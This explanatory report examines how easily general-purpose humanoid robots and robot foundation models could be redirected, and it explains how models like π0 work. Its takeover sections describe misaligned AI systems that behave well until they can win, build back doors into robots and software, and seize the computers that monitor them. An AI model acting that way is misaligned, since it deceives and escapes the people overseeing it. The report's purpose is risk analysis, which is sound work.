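# General-purpose humanoid robots and robot foundation models as retaskable capacity

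## What general-purpose robots are and why it matters whether they can be redirected

A general-purpose humanoid robot is a machine with a torso, two arms and usually two legs, sold to do many different jobs in places built for people. It differs from the robots that factories have used for decades, such as the welding arm in a car plant, which is bolted to the floor and runs one program that moves its welding gun through the same points on every car body. The humanoids that Figure, Tesla and their rivals are trying to build would carry boxes one day and sort parts the next because a supervisor asked them to in ordinary words, without anyone writing a new program or changing a tool.

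Existing humanoids only partly fit that picture. How well they fit it matters to factory owners. It also matters to people who study AI risk, because a robot that can take up new work for its owner may also do so for whoever takes control of it from the owner. If such robots became common, a criminal group, a hostile state or an AI system with its own aims could gain a workforce by seizing them.

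### Machines for one job and machines for many

By definition, the welding arm is already a flexible machine. The international vocabulary of robotics, ISO (2021), defines an industrial robot as "reprogrammable" and "multipurpose", among other things. Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, the statistical yearbook of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, the industry's trade body), explains both words using an older edition of the standard. An arm is reprogrammable if someone can change its motions without altering its mechanics, and multipurpose if someone can adapt it to a different application, with physical alteration if necessary. A draft revision of the vocabulary, ISO (2025), distinguishes an application, a general area of work, from a task, a specific piece of work within it. A programmer can therefore redirect a welding arm to a new seam from a keyboard, but to make it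 stack pallets, someone has to replace its welding gun with a gripper and arrange for boxes to arrive within reach.

Most of what ties the arm to its job is therefore the equipment and software around it. ISO's term "robot system" includes the arm, the tool, the sensors, the weld controller and the task program, the instructions for that one job. System integrators often buy the arms and assemble all this into a working factory cell. Müller adds that hand-guided programming and online libraries of ready-made programs may make the integrator unnecessary for simple jobs, so some arms are much easier to reassign than others. At the other extreme, some machines never had a second use, such as automated warehouse racks or the equipment that places parts on circuit boards, and the IFR generally leaves these out of its robot counts. Task-specific equipment means any machinery built or programmed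 for one job, even if its arm could in principle do another.

A general-purpose robot, by contrast, is one that its maker sells to do many different jobs, whatever its shape. Two arms on a wheeled base can qualify, but a humanoid sold only to greet hotel guests would not. In IFR's *Humanoid Robots* (2025), the federation's president, Takayuki Ito, gives the usual reason for the humanoid form, which is that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit the human body. Makers that choose this form expect the jobs to be in those surroundings. Definitions of the form vary. ISO's draft requires a body, head and limbs that look and move like a human's, and gives the humanoid as its example of a robot on two legs. Several makers also sell wheeled versions, and market counts differ on whether to include them.

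A robot's body makes a range of movements possible, and a program has to choose among them. Roboticists call this program a policy. It takes in what the robot senses and outputs the robot's next movements. In newer robots the policy is usually a neural network, which learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. A robot foundation model is a large policy, or the base of one, trained on data from many tasks and often from many different robots. One important type, the vision-language-action model (VLA), takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements, so the instruction replaces the old task program. ISO calls the person who prepares a task program a "task programmer". With a VLA, anyone who can type a sentence could do that job, provided that the model's training was broad enough for the sentence to produce the right movements. Much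 of the disagreement about these machines is about whether their training is broad enough.

Retasking means giving a robot a job other than the one its owner deployed it to do. It can take very little work or a great deal. In the easiest case, the robot does the new job zero-shot, meaning from an instruction alone, with no extra training. If that fails, someone can record demonstrations, usually by steering the robot through the job correctly several times, and then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on that small set of recordings. A person can also bypass the policy and steer the robot remotely for the whole job, which is called teleoperation. If a job needs a different hand, a stronger motor or a tool the robot doesn't have, the humanoid needs new hardware, just as the welding arm would.

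### Who builds the robots and the models

In the United States, the best-known makers are Figure, in California; Tesla, which makes Optimus; Agility, an Oregon company that makes Digit; and 1X, which makes NEO, a robot meant for homes. Boston Dynamics, long famous for its videos of the humanoid Atlas, belongs to the South Korean carmaker Hyundai. In October 2026, Boston Dynamics appointed Rohit Prasad, formerly Amazon's head scientist for AI, as chief executive (Pearl 2026, *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout*). The leading Chinese makers include Unitree (based in Hangzhou), AgiBot and UBTech.

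Robot makers get some of their models from other companies. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up, focuses on models that can run on other firms' robots. Google DeepMind builds robot models alongside its language models, and Nvidia offers both models and the chips to run them on. *The Robots Cometh* (Campbell, 2026), a profile of Unitree's founder Wang Xingxing, notes that Nvidia's Jetson Thor chip is going into a Unitree humanoid for research institutions. Robot makers are also developing their own AI. TechRadar's *'The beginning of The Matrix'* describes a Unitree project for humanoids that improve themselves. A single robot's body, chip and model may therefore come from three suppliers, and more than one of them may be able to access its software.

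### Three routes to physical power

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay by the philanthropy executive Holden Karnofsky, considers what such a system could do if it turned on people, leaving aside why it might. An obvious objection is that software has no body and people can switch off its servers. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, treats the lack of a body as a serious constraint, because today's AI systems depend on human hands and the most dangerous physical acts need several people to cooperate. An AI might win that cooperation with money, deception or threats, all of which Karnofsky considers, but people can refuse and tell others. An AI that wanted physical power without relying on people would have three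 main ways to get it.

An AI could seize weapons. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how AI with strong hacking skills might take control of robots and autonomous systems that a state's military has already deployed. The paper is about a small group of people using AI to take over a country, but an AI working for itself could use the same hacking. It would not need the whole arsenal, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from stepping in. However, armed forces guard their weapons more closely than most owners guard their equipment, and many weapons still need people to load, move and fire them.

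AI could use general-purpose robots to build its own industry. The most extreme version is what the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems joined to mines, power plants, chip factories and robots that could keep themselves running and growing if every human died. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, which is about economic growth rather than takeover, predicts that AI will direct human workers first and that fully autonomous robot factories will follow. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined car factories converting to robot production much as civilian plants converted to arms production in wartime. How long this would take is very uncertain. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance below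 10% even within twenty, with a median of fifty years.

It could also take over civilian machines that already exist. In Karnofsky's essay, this takes the AI little effort because people would do most of the work. Companies would put AI in charge of cars and robots because it was profitable, and the AI systems would behave well while their numbers grew, acting together only when they could win. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), warns that hostile states and misaligned AI could hijack such machines in large numbers. Hijacking would save time because factories have already built the robots, and their owners have already charged them and put them where they work.

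These routes can overlap. Captured civilian robots could staff a weapons plant, or keep a data centre running after its technicians had walked out. Coefficient Giving also points out that an AI might be able to do catastrophic harm with much less than a robot army, for example by running a biology laboratory. So how useful captured civilian robots would be depends heavily on which jobs they can do.

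Someone who captures a welding line can stop it, wreck it or keep welding cars. Stopping or wrecking it may do serious damage, but the captor gains no labour for other purposes. A humanoid that could learn to load trucks, replace server parts or repair other humanoids would provide that labour. Wang, the founder of Unitree, has described this flexibility as reassuring. He told Campbell that if society finds that robots do badly in some sector or dislikes having them there, "we can easily pivot and re-direct their application to other fields". He was thinking of the public's wishes, but if robots are that easy to redirect, a captor could redirect them just as easily.

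### Two questions, and what could answer them

Retaskable capacity is the amount of useful work that a new controller could get from existing machines on a new job. A rough way to write it is:

retaskable capacity = robots in working order × share the new controller can command × worker-equivalents per robot on the new job

A worker-equivalent is the output of one person working full time on the same job. In a hypothetical case, someone who gained control of a quarter of 100,000 robots, each a fifth as productive as a person at the new job, would have 5,000 worker-equivalents. If each robot were only a hundredth as productive as a person, they would have 250.

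Estimating how much retaskable capacity these robots will add requires knowing how much easier they are to redirect than task-specific equipment, and how far to trust forecasts of their numbers. The two factors multiply, so the robots will add little if they cannot change jobs or if hardly anyone buys them.

We can identify by reasoning the features that ought to matter for redirecting a robot, such as legs, hands and a model that accepts plain language, and explain why an arm in a welding cell lacks them. But we can't work out the last number in the formula by reasoning alone.

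In laboratory trials, researchers give a robot a task or a room that was absent from its training and record the success rate, the share of trials in which it completes the whole task. Wang uses a similar rate to define a "ChatGPT moment" for humanoids, which he says will come when a robot can carry out 80% of spoken requests in surroundings that are 80% unfamiliar. He expects this in two to ten years. Even at that level, if a job took ten requests in a row and each succeeded 80% of the time independently of the others, the robot would finish without a failure in only about 11% of attempts (0.8 to the tenth power). At 99% per request, it would do so about 90% of the time. Real robots can sometimes retry a failed step, which helps them finish more jobs, but some failures, such as breaking a glass, can't be undone.

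A harder problem is that such trials test a robot's body together with its current policy, and a capable AI that took over the robot might bring a better one. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* points out that people already drive, operate on patients and run factories remotely, and that an AI as able as a person could do the same with suitable machinery. Cotra and Lee disagree about whether humanoids are suitable. Cotra suspects that the robots' "brains" limit them more than their bodies do, in which case today's success rates would understate what a strong controller could do with the same hardware. Lee doubts that the bodies are good enough, arguing that human hands have far better touch and control, and that a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is no use without somebody to repair it. If Lee is right, better software would help much less, and a captured fleet would start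 shrinking within days unless it could repair itself.

Security findings bear on the middle term of the formula. A researcher who breaks into a robot shows that an outsider can give it orders, and sometimes the same flaw gives access to every robot of that model. The break-in doesn't show that the robot would do anything useful when ordered, because making a robot fall over or send out its camera feed is much easier than making it wire a building.

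Deployment records, by contrast, show robots at work for customers who have other ways to get the job done. They are weak evidence of what a robot could do, because one that has spent a year moving the same bins may be capable of other tasks that the customer didn't need. Records for humanoids also cover only a short period. For industrial arms, the IFR has figures by application that in some cases go back to 1993, though it mostly estimates the number in use by assuming that every arm works for exactly twelve years. Nobody has a comparable service life to assume for humanoids. The IFR has invited humanoid makers to take part in the survey for its 2026 reports.

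Too few robots exist today to make taking them over worth attempting, so any judgment about when there might be enough depends on forecasts. Many of these come from companies that want to sell humanoids, or from banks describing a market to investors. The IFR said in May 2026 that mass adoption of humanoids as universal factory helpers or household machines would not come in the near or medium term, but its members sell the industrial arms that humanoids might one day displace. Lee is doubtful for a different reason. He says that for most tasks a simpler and cheaper robot can do 90% of the work while a person does the rest, so buyers may never want general-purpose machines in the numbers that their makers plan for. He has also been too optimistic about robots in the past. Six years before his conversation with Cotra, he wrote that small delivery robots on pavements seemed about to be everywhere.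 The robots worked and the company that made them grew, but they are still not everywhere, and Lee could not say exactly why.

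## The argument that general-purpose robots are easier to redirect

Vermeer and colleagues, the RAND researchers who warned of mass hijacking, consider what could happen if general-purpose robots became common and were controlled by artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. They compare the robots to limbs and the AI to a brain. Because the AI is software, someone can replace it remotely, so an attacker might be "one software update or hack away" from acting wherever a robot already works.

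### RAND's case

Vermeer and colleagues worry most about robots that would combine mobility, dexterous hands and an onboard computer powerful enough to run an AGI model. A robot that can move can reach a target, and with good hands it can use whatever it finds there. Running the model onboard would let it keep working after someone cuts its network connection.

They rate general-purpose robots as riskier than specialised ones because a hijacker can do more with them. A hacked humanoid, for example, can do much more harm than a hacked robot vacuum cleaner. Owners and hijackers want the same abilities, so most ways of limiting the danger, such as steering designers towards specialised machines, also give up some of the benefit.

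The paper includes a table of possible harms, sorted by who controls the robots and how bad the harm is:

| Who controls the robots | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | Stalking or threatening leaders, key staff and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency that combines people, AI and robots | General war fought with people, AI and robots |
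| Organised group | Stalking or threatening opposing groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty attacks |
| Individual | Stalking people and their families, extortion | Single or occasional assaults | A mass-casualty attack | No entry |

The table has no separate row for a misaligned AI, but elsewhere in the paper Vermeer and colleagues list it with hostile states as an attacker that could coordinate robots on a large scale. They give no probabilities. Many of the entries also require little of the robots, since a drone can follow someone home or crash into a crowd without learning a new task.

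The same is true of their most detailed scenario, an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks in the area, while other vehicles block the roads against emergency crews and driverless locomotives block the railway. The attack endangers a million people and disrupts a third of the country's container shipping capacity. But nearly all of these machines would be doing what their makers built them to do, travel and carry things. Robots with hands would be most useful earlier, for obtaining and loading the explosives. The scenario gives good reason to guard connected vehicles, but less reason to think that humanoids add a new kind of danger. The paper's headline numbers have a similar problem. To show that robots will vastly outnumber the US government's civilian and military staff, Vermeer and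 colleagues added up mobile robots, driverless vehicles and drones, few of which have hands.

They themselves expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and think existing security practices could contain the risks if people applied them properly. They note that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive and that robot foundation models had many unsolved problems at the time of writing. Before the software update in their warning could work, someone would have to build the AGI, manufacturers would have to sell capable robots in large numbers, and many of those robots would have to share a weakness.

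### Robots in earlier takeover arguments

Robots had a smaller part in earlier writing about AI takeover. In his 2022 essay for Cold Takes, Karnofsky mentions remotely operated robots only in passing and focuses more on how many AIs there would be. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could then supply 10^16 seconds of running time, enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each.

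Karnofsky's AIs are numerous but have few bodies, so they would first seek a headquarters with property and servers that people could not easily shut down. Human allies might rent it for them. There they could make weapons and robots, or help unsuspecting manufacturers build robots with hidden back doors that would let the AIs take control later. Robots that people already relied on would matter towards the end, when the AIs turned openly against their owners and people struggled to get any work out of them. AIs can withhold labour like this without retasking any robots.

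The researcher Carl Shulman, whom Karnofsky thanks for discussing the essay, gave more physical detail in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Shulman expected a rapidly improving AI to start with software, which it could upgrade everywhere at once, and then move on to machines that computers can already operate. By running many cars and robots in parallel and learning from the results, it would get "very good robot controllers". When Patel asked whether existing robots had the dexterity for much physical labour, Shulman said he thought they could do "quite a bit in place", but that there were not very many of them. He said wheels could often replace legs, and hands were probably the scarcest part. Manufacturers make few robot hands, partly because nobody has had the software to use them well, and the low volume keeps them expensive.

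In Shulman's account, therefore, people supply the hands at first. An AI could coach an untrained worker through a smartphone and headset while car factories switched to making robots. The car industry builds more than 60 million vehicles a year, and Shulman reckoned that the same mass of machinery would make a billion human-sized robots. (At a tonne and a half per car, that is 90 kilograms per robot.)

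In the second half of the interview, Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, which covers AI takeover, Shulman says a large civilian robot industry could give an AI physical control even if no government had built a robot army, because AI would already be operating the industry and would have designed its software to be vulnerable. But he thinks people will have lost by then, because the decisive moment is when AI systems gain control of the computers that train and monitor them. An AI that could not wait for the robots would use cyberattacks, biological weapons or deals with governments, none of which needs much equipment.

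Coefficient Giving gives a different reason to care about robots: an AI that still depended on people for maintenance would endanger itself by attacking them. On this view, robots matter less for winning a takeover than for surviving afterwards. In its research note, Coefficient Giving leaves open whether a "robot army" would most need dexterity, long unsupervised operation, self-repair or coordination. It credits the point about survival to Cotra, whose work also supplied Karnofsky's computing estimates. Because these writers have learned from one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

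### Retaskable capacity as a product

None of them estimates how much work a hijacker could get from a given number of robots. In the rough formula given earlier, the last term, worker-equivalents per robot, depends on the robots' bodies, their speed and their hours, so it helps to split it up:

retaskable capacity = N × c × b × r × h

The values below are invented to show how the multiplication works.

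| Factor | Meaning | Invented value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Robots in working order | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| c | Share of them that the new controller can command | 0.2 | 200,000 |
| b | Share of the commanded robots whose bodies can do the new job | 0.5 | 100,000 |
| r | Output per hour, relative to a person doing that job | 0.2 | 20,000 |
| h | Hours worked, relative to a full-time person | 2 | 40,000 |

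N falls as robots break down, unless someone repairs them. The value of c depends on security, and one shared flaw can raise it suddenly. The value of b depends on the job, since most humanoids might be able to carry a box but very few might be able to thread a cable through a wall. Both the body and the policy affect r, which should include time lost to dropped objects and second attempts. For h, a robot working all 168 hours of the week would work 4.2 times as long as someone on a 40-hour week, but charging and repairs keep the real figure lower.

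In the invented case, the new controller gets the work of 40,000 people. If the job needs nimble fingers and only one robot in a hundred has them, b falls to 0.01 and the result drops to 800. Better security-breaking and software could raise that to at most 42,000, barely more than in the original case, and only if the controller commanded all million robots and each suitable one matched a person's speed around the clock.

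The order of the factors also matters, because b describes only the robots the controller has captured. Suppose that half of the million robots have good hands, half have simple clamps, and each kind comes from a different maker. An attacker who breaks into only the robots with clamps can't use them for a job that needs fingers, even though half of all the robots could do it.

The formula also covers task-specific equipment. A welding arm has a b close to 1 for welding and close to 0 for most other work, until someone changes its tool. A general-purpose robot is supposed to have a fairly high b for many jobs, which would make each robot easier to redirect. But the capacity of a group of machines also depends on how many there are. If 1% of ten million arms suited a new job, they would supply 100,000 usable bodies, as many as 200,000 humanoids of which half were suitable.

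### The time needed for retasking

The formula gives a rate of work and leaves out how long the robots take to start. For a hijacker, the delay can matter more than the rate:

total work = retaskable capacity × (time in control − time to retask)

A hijacker gets no work from the robots if retasking them takes longer than the hijacker can keep control. A group that held 40,000 worker-equivalents for four weeks and spent one week retasking them would get three weeks of work, or 120,000 person-weeks. An attacker planning violence that lasts one afternoon can tolerate hardly any delay, whereas an AI trying to run power stations without people could accept months of delay if nobody could take the robots back.

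The delay in redirecting robots may include writing or training a new policy, fetching tools and moving the robots to the job. A patient attacker could do much of this in advance. An AI could train policies in simulation, or on robots that it operated legitimately, and install them everywhere on the same day. Its delay would then be shorter than the days an honest owner needs to teach a robot a new job. Moving the robots would still take time. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile, where the work has to be done on site, so a humanoid in a Chicago kitchen couldn't help.

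How long the hijacker keeps control depends partly on how owners can stop the robots. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research laboratory for the safety of AI that acts in the physical world, point out that shutting down a scattered fleet may mean going to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network connection would let the owner stop the robots sooner, but it could also give an intruder a way in. As long as people control the electricity, they can also keep the robots from charging, and the robots will soon stop.

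### An AI that brings its own controller

Today's success rates may understate r, since a new controller can replace a robot's policy. An AI capable enough to seize a large fleet might also be capable enough to control it well, leaving only the robots' bodies to limit r. In 2026 several groups tested a modest version of this idea by having general AI models operate robots directly, without special training on robots.

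In January, Tsui, Fang and Hwu (*Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, 2026) used a Claude agent framework designed for writing software to control simulated robots, without changing its reasoning loop. The agent was nearly as successful as VLAs trained on up to 100 demonstrations per task, although the agent and the VLAs received different observations. In June, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (*Project Fetch*, 2026) revisited an experiment in which Anthropic staff with no robotics expertise had programmed an off-the-shelf robot dog. According to Benzinga, Claude Opus 4.7 now matched or beat the human teams on the tasks tested, but it could not steer a beach ball accurately back to the start. Anthropic said this was far from having "solved robotics".

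The clearest evidence about the controller comes from *VIA* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study that kept the robot the same and changed only the AI model, so any improvement came from the model. Each model received a picture of the scene with a virtual gripper drawn on top. It moved the virtual gripper until the position looked right, and a simple program then moved the real gripper there. After each move, the model checked the result and chose the next position. In simulation, each model made ten attempts at each of six tasks, such as opening a drawer and fitting a square nut onto a peg. Three OpenAI models, from the weakest to the strongest, succeeded in 38%, 73% and 100% of attempts, and three Claude models succeeded in 43%, 65% and 85%.

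Hu and colleagues then had the strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, operate a wheeled robot with a single gripper in a real room. It succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, which included folding a towel, putting a toy in a drawer and wiping a mark off a table. In its one failure, it grabbed the stem of a lamp instead of the chain, which was the same colour. In simulation, Astra still succeeded 93% of the time without help from the virtual gripper.

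These tasks were short, and a broader test gave more mixed results. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Astra's control of robots on twelve sets of manipulation tasks. Astra did much better than two robot foundation models that had received no extra training for the tasks. It stated the aim of each movement as it made it, so the researchers could see which movements failed and why. In about half of its successful attempts, Astra corrected at least one failed movement. A robot that can recover like this is more useful to a new controller than one that has to get every step right, because the new controller will often be working with unfamiliar objects and rooms.

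Only 0.2% of Astra's failures were movements that contradicted its stated aim, such as going to the wrong object. This figure excludes cases where Astra faithfully carried out a foolish aim. Most failures were physical. On most of the task sets, the most common problem was failing to grasp an object or losing grip of it, while on tasks such as plugging in a connector, it was lining up the parts. Astra itself sorted the failures. Human annotators initially agreed with it about 79% of the time on whether a movement had succeeded, and agreement rose above 90% after they reviewed the disputed cases.

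Cotra and Lee disagree about whether humanoids fail because of their hardware or their software, and Du and colleagues found some support for each view in these failures. Three in five failed grasps went wrong as the gripper closed, usually because it was slightly too high or too far to one side. Better software could correct that with the same hardware. In the plugging and fitting tasks, Astra relied on cameras alone and had trouble judging gaps of about a millimetre, where a person would feel the parts touch. New software can't add a sense of touch to a robot that lacks one.

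Astra also depended on other software for part of its skill. *Embo-Harness* (2026) reports that, without task-specific training, general models succeeded in only 20% of trials when they controlled a robot's joints directly and 40% when they wrote out a series of movements frame by frame. These models are better at choosing where a hand should go than at commanding each joint to get it there. A hijacker might avoid this problem by keeping the maker's balance and movement software and replacing only the part that decides what to do. The hijacker would then need access to the maker's software, and a humanoid would move only in the ways that software allowed.

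Speed is also a limit. Hu and colleagues say their method is too slow for tasks like catching a ball, and an attempt at most tasks cost a few dollars. If a robot takes twenty minutes over a job that a person does in one, r is 0.05 however reliably it finishes. But a slow model can be used to train a faster one. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), a general model operated a robot, using a few successful demonstrations as a guide, and the recordings were used to train a smaller policy that ran locally. An AI with thousands of captured robots could collect far more recordings, which is close to what Shulman described in 2023.

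The controller may not need a data centre either. *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) that ran on one workstation and adapted written procedures to new objects without further training. The model was far from AGI, but the result suggests that RAND's requirement for a powerful onboard computer may be too strict for simple jobs.

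### What software cannot supply

Lee's doubts about robot bodies include batteries as well as hands and worn-out motors. He pictures a prototype that runs for only an hour or two on a charge. In the formula, poor hands lower b, short battery life lowers h, and breakdowns steadily lower N. A better policy might reduce wear by moving the robot more gently, but it can't increase the battery's capacity.

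A separate objection is that an intelligent AI may still lack physical skill, because people learn much of their manual skill through practice. Alt and colleagues reject the idea that a superintelligent language model would simply solve robotics. They see robotics as many different abilities, which AI will acquire gradually as companies train and use it in the real world. Their example is π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence that can work in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. They credit this to its training on a mix of data from several kinds of robots, web images and human labels, as well as to the web-trained model it is built on. *MotorMind* (2026) likewise describes robot foundation models as limited by the range of robot movements in their training data, so a new setting or robot body usually requires new demonstrations.

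The 2026 experiments weaken this objection. For slow work with a simple gripper, a general model with no robot training can already do better than specialised models that have not practised the task. The objection is stronger for work that is fast or depends on touch. Hu and colleagues leave hands that can move in more ways than a simple gripper to future work. Robot data of every kind is scarce, and touch data is especially scarce because many robots lack the sensors to record it.

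Knowledge of particular workplaces may be even harder to get. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories, because the workers know settings and remedies that nobody wrote down. A hijacked humanoid sent to an unfamiliar plant would have the same problem, even with perfect hands. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this kind of knowledge because automating the work would be profitable, and expects more capable systems to learn the rest by trial and error. If she is right, an AI would know most about the valuable jobs companies had already begun to automate, which may include jobs in the chip factories and power plants it would need.

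### Whether the human shape matters

Much of the flexibility that people associate with humanoids comes from their software, which will also run on other machines. A wheeled base with two good hands and a large computer would have all three of the features RAND identifies as dangerous, none of which is a human shape. In the Stanford experiments, the same AI model operated a fixed arm in simulation and a wheeled robot in a real room without retraining for either. By contrast, a humanoid that can only replay stored routines is about as hard to redirect as a welding arm, because somebody has to write a new program for it.

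A robot's body limits where that flexibility is useful. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* describes how engineers traditionally programmed a robot and locked it in a metal cage to repeat its task, and how safety standards relied on knowing the path the arm would take. A general AI model could let a caged arm do new tasks, but only with objects within its reach. With wheels, a robot could get to most of a warehouse or hospital. Legs add stairs and rough ground, and a person's height and width help in places built for people. Lee's examples of work that will need people for a long time, such as climbing telephone poles and moving through crawl spaces, are impossible on wheels, and today's humanoids would probably fail at them too. For indoor work on level floors, hands are likely to matter much more than legs, as Shulman also thought.

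A count of humanoids could therefore miss much of the retaskable capacity. If factories used general models to control the arms they already own, every arm with a camera and an all-purpose gripper would become easier to redirect, even if the factories bought no humanoids. The gain would be much smaller for arms that hold welding guns or paint sprayers.

### What buyers would rather have

The same software could also strengthen the case for the cheaper option Lee expects, pairing a simple machine with a human helper, which would keep the number of general-purpose robots small. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) describes humanoids as promising for specialised industrial and healthcare roles, but lists cost, technical complexity, energy use, safety and the quality of training data as obstacles to wider use.

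If Lee is right, a hijacker would find many robots but few suited to any particular new job. Many would also still have people beside them who could refuse to help. Robots that need a person for the last 1% of a task leave an AI nearly as dependent on human cooperation as it was before, because the rest of the task can stall without that person's help.

Cotra expects the jobs that are easy to automate with specialised machines to run out. She compares physical work to office work, where programmers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, but general language models then made it possible to automate essays, conversation and coding at about the same time. Mining, construction and robot repair involve so many different tasks and surprises that she thinks building a machine for each task will be impractical. Lee concedes that large numbers of cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could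 still do most tasks if people redesigned equipment to suit them, perhaps with bigger knobs. An owner could make those changes over several years, but a hijacker would have to use the equipment as it was, unless owners had already adapted it.

Buyers might also get more flexibility than they asked for. Many cash machines and shop tills contain general-purpose computers because mass production made them cheaper than single-purpose ones. If mass production made humanoids cheap enough, a warehouse might buy them just to move bins. It would then own machines that could do many other jobs, without having paid for that ability or tested it.

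## How one learned model runs many tasks

With a single vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot can fold shirts, clear tables and bag groceries without a separate program for each job. Physical Intelligence has described its VLAs in unusual detail since it released π0 in October 2024, so they are a good example of how such a model works and where someone could change a robot's job.

### From camera images to movements

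π0 was built on a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the web that can, for example, answer questions about a photograph. Such models output only text, as Physical Intelligence points out, but motors need numerical commands. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) therefore attached a smaller network, which they call the action expert, to produce those commands. The vision-language model has 3 billion parameters and the action expert has 300 million.

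Each cycle begins with two or three camera images, the written instruction and the current angles of the robot's joints. The vision-language part processes the images and words. The action expert combines the result with the joint angles and outputs an action chunk, a list of the next 50 movement commands. Most of Physical Intelligence's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second. The robot carries out the first 25, then takes new images and starts again.

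Computing a chunk of actions takes 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. The robot follows each chunk without checking new camera images until the next one arrives, so if a plate slips from its gripper at the wrong moment, it may continue the lifting motion for half a second. Chunks still seem to work much better than single actions. Black and colleagues trained an earlier VLA, OpenVLA, on the same data and found that it struggled, which they attributed to its inability to output chunks.

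### How the model learns to move

π0's action expert uses flow matching, a method also found in image generators, in which the network learns to turn random numbers into one plausible movement. This avoids a problem with training the network to predict the average movement that people made in each situation. People do the same thing in different ways, and if half of them reach round a mug to the left and half to the right, the average movement goes straight into the mug.

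For each training example, the computer mixes a recorded movement with noise:

X = τA + (1 − τ)ε

Here A is the recorded chunk of 50 commands, and ε is a chunk of the same size filled with random numbers from a bell curve. The mixing number τ lies between 0 and 1, where 0 gives pure noise and 1 gives the recording. As τ rises, the mixture X moves in a straight line from ε to A, so its rate of change is A − ε. The network sees only the mixture and the robot's situation, and has to predict that rate. Training makes its average error as small as possible:

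L(θ) = E ‖v(X, o, τ; θ) − (A − ε)‖²

The observation, o, consists of the images, instruction and joint angles. The network's parameters are θ, and its prediction, v, has one number for every number in the chunk. The double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of the squared errors across the chunk, and E means the average over recordings, noise and values of τ. The result is the loss, L, which training reduces by adjusting θ. Black and colleagues print the target with the opposite sign, ε − A, but their method of generating movements works only with A − ε. *From Pixels to Actions* (Fan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) uses A − ε for a newer model, NEO-VLA.

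When the robot is working, there is no recording to aim for. The computer fills X with fresh noise, sets τ to 0, and repeats this step ten times, raising τ by 0.1 each time:

new X = X + 0.1 × v(X, o, τ; θ)

Suppose one number in the chunk starts at −0.4 and should end at 0.8. The correct rate is 1.2, so ten steps of 0.12 take the number exactly there. In practice, several movements may be reasonable at first, and the early predictions blend them. As the chunk gets closer to one of these movements, the predictions settle on it. Different starting noise might take the hand around the other side of the mug.

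### One instruction from start to finish

π0 can follow an instruction such as "pick up the napkin", but for longer jobs it often needs another model to break the work into steps. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, trained a single model to do both. Suppose someone tells a wheeled robot with two arms to put the dishes in the sink, in a kitchen absent from its training data. From the camera images and the instruction, the model first writes a subtask, such as "pick up the cup". The action expert then produces a chunk of movements for that subtask. Simple controllers drive each motor towards its target, and no other software plans the path or checks for collisions. As the scene changes, the model writes new subtasks and works its way through the dishes.

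The split has a simple mathematical form:

P(a, s | o, ℓ) = P(s | o, ℓ) × P(a | o, s)

This gives the probability that the model will choose subtask s and movements a, given observation o and the person's instruction ℓ. The last factor contains s but not ℓ, so the original instruction affects the movements only through the subtask. If the subtask is to pick up a cup, the arm would do it the same way whether the person had asked the robot to wash the dishes or steal them.

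In mock homes, the robot did better when π0.5 chose the subtasks than when a human expert did. It did worst when GPT-4, a general model with no robot training, chose them. GPT-6 Astra has since directed a robot well in the Stanford tests, so the GPT-4 result is no longer a good guide to general models.

A planner can run more slowly than the part that moves the robot, because one subtask may last several seconds while the arms need new commands many times a second. π0.5 uses the same network for planning and movement, at different rates. Several models for humanoids use two networks. Figure's Helix and Nvidia's GR00T N1 each pair a vision-language model, which updates about ten times a second or less, with a faster network that outputs movements. On a legged robot, additional software usually keeps the body balanced.

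### Predicting what the cameras will see

Verbal instructions leave out many details that matter to a robot. "Open the fridge door", for example, doesn't specify where to grip the handle. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) therefore supplements the words with pictures. A separate image generator uses the current camera views and the subtask to draw what the cameras should see when the subtask is finished. It draws new pictures whenever the subtask changes, or after four seconds. The VLA then has the easier problem of finding movements that lead from the current view to the pictured one.

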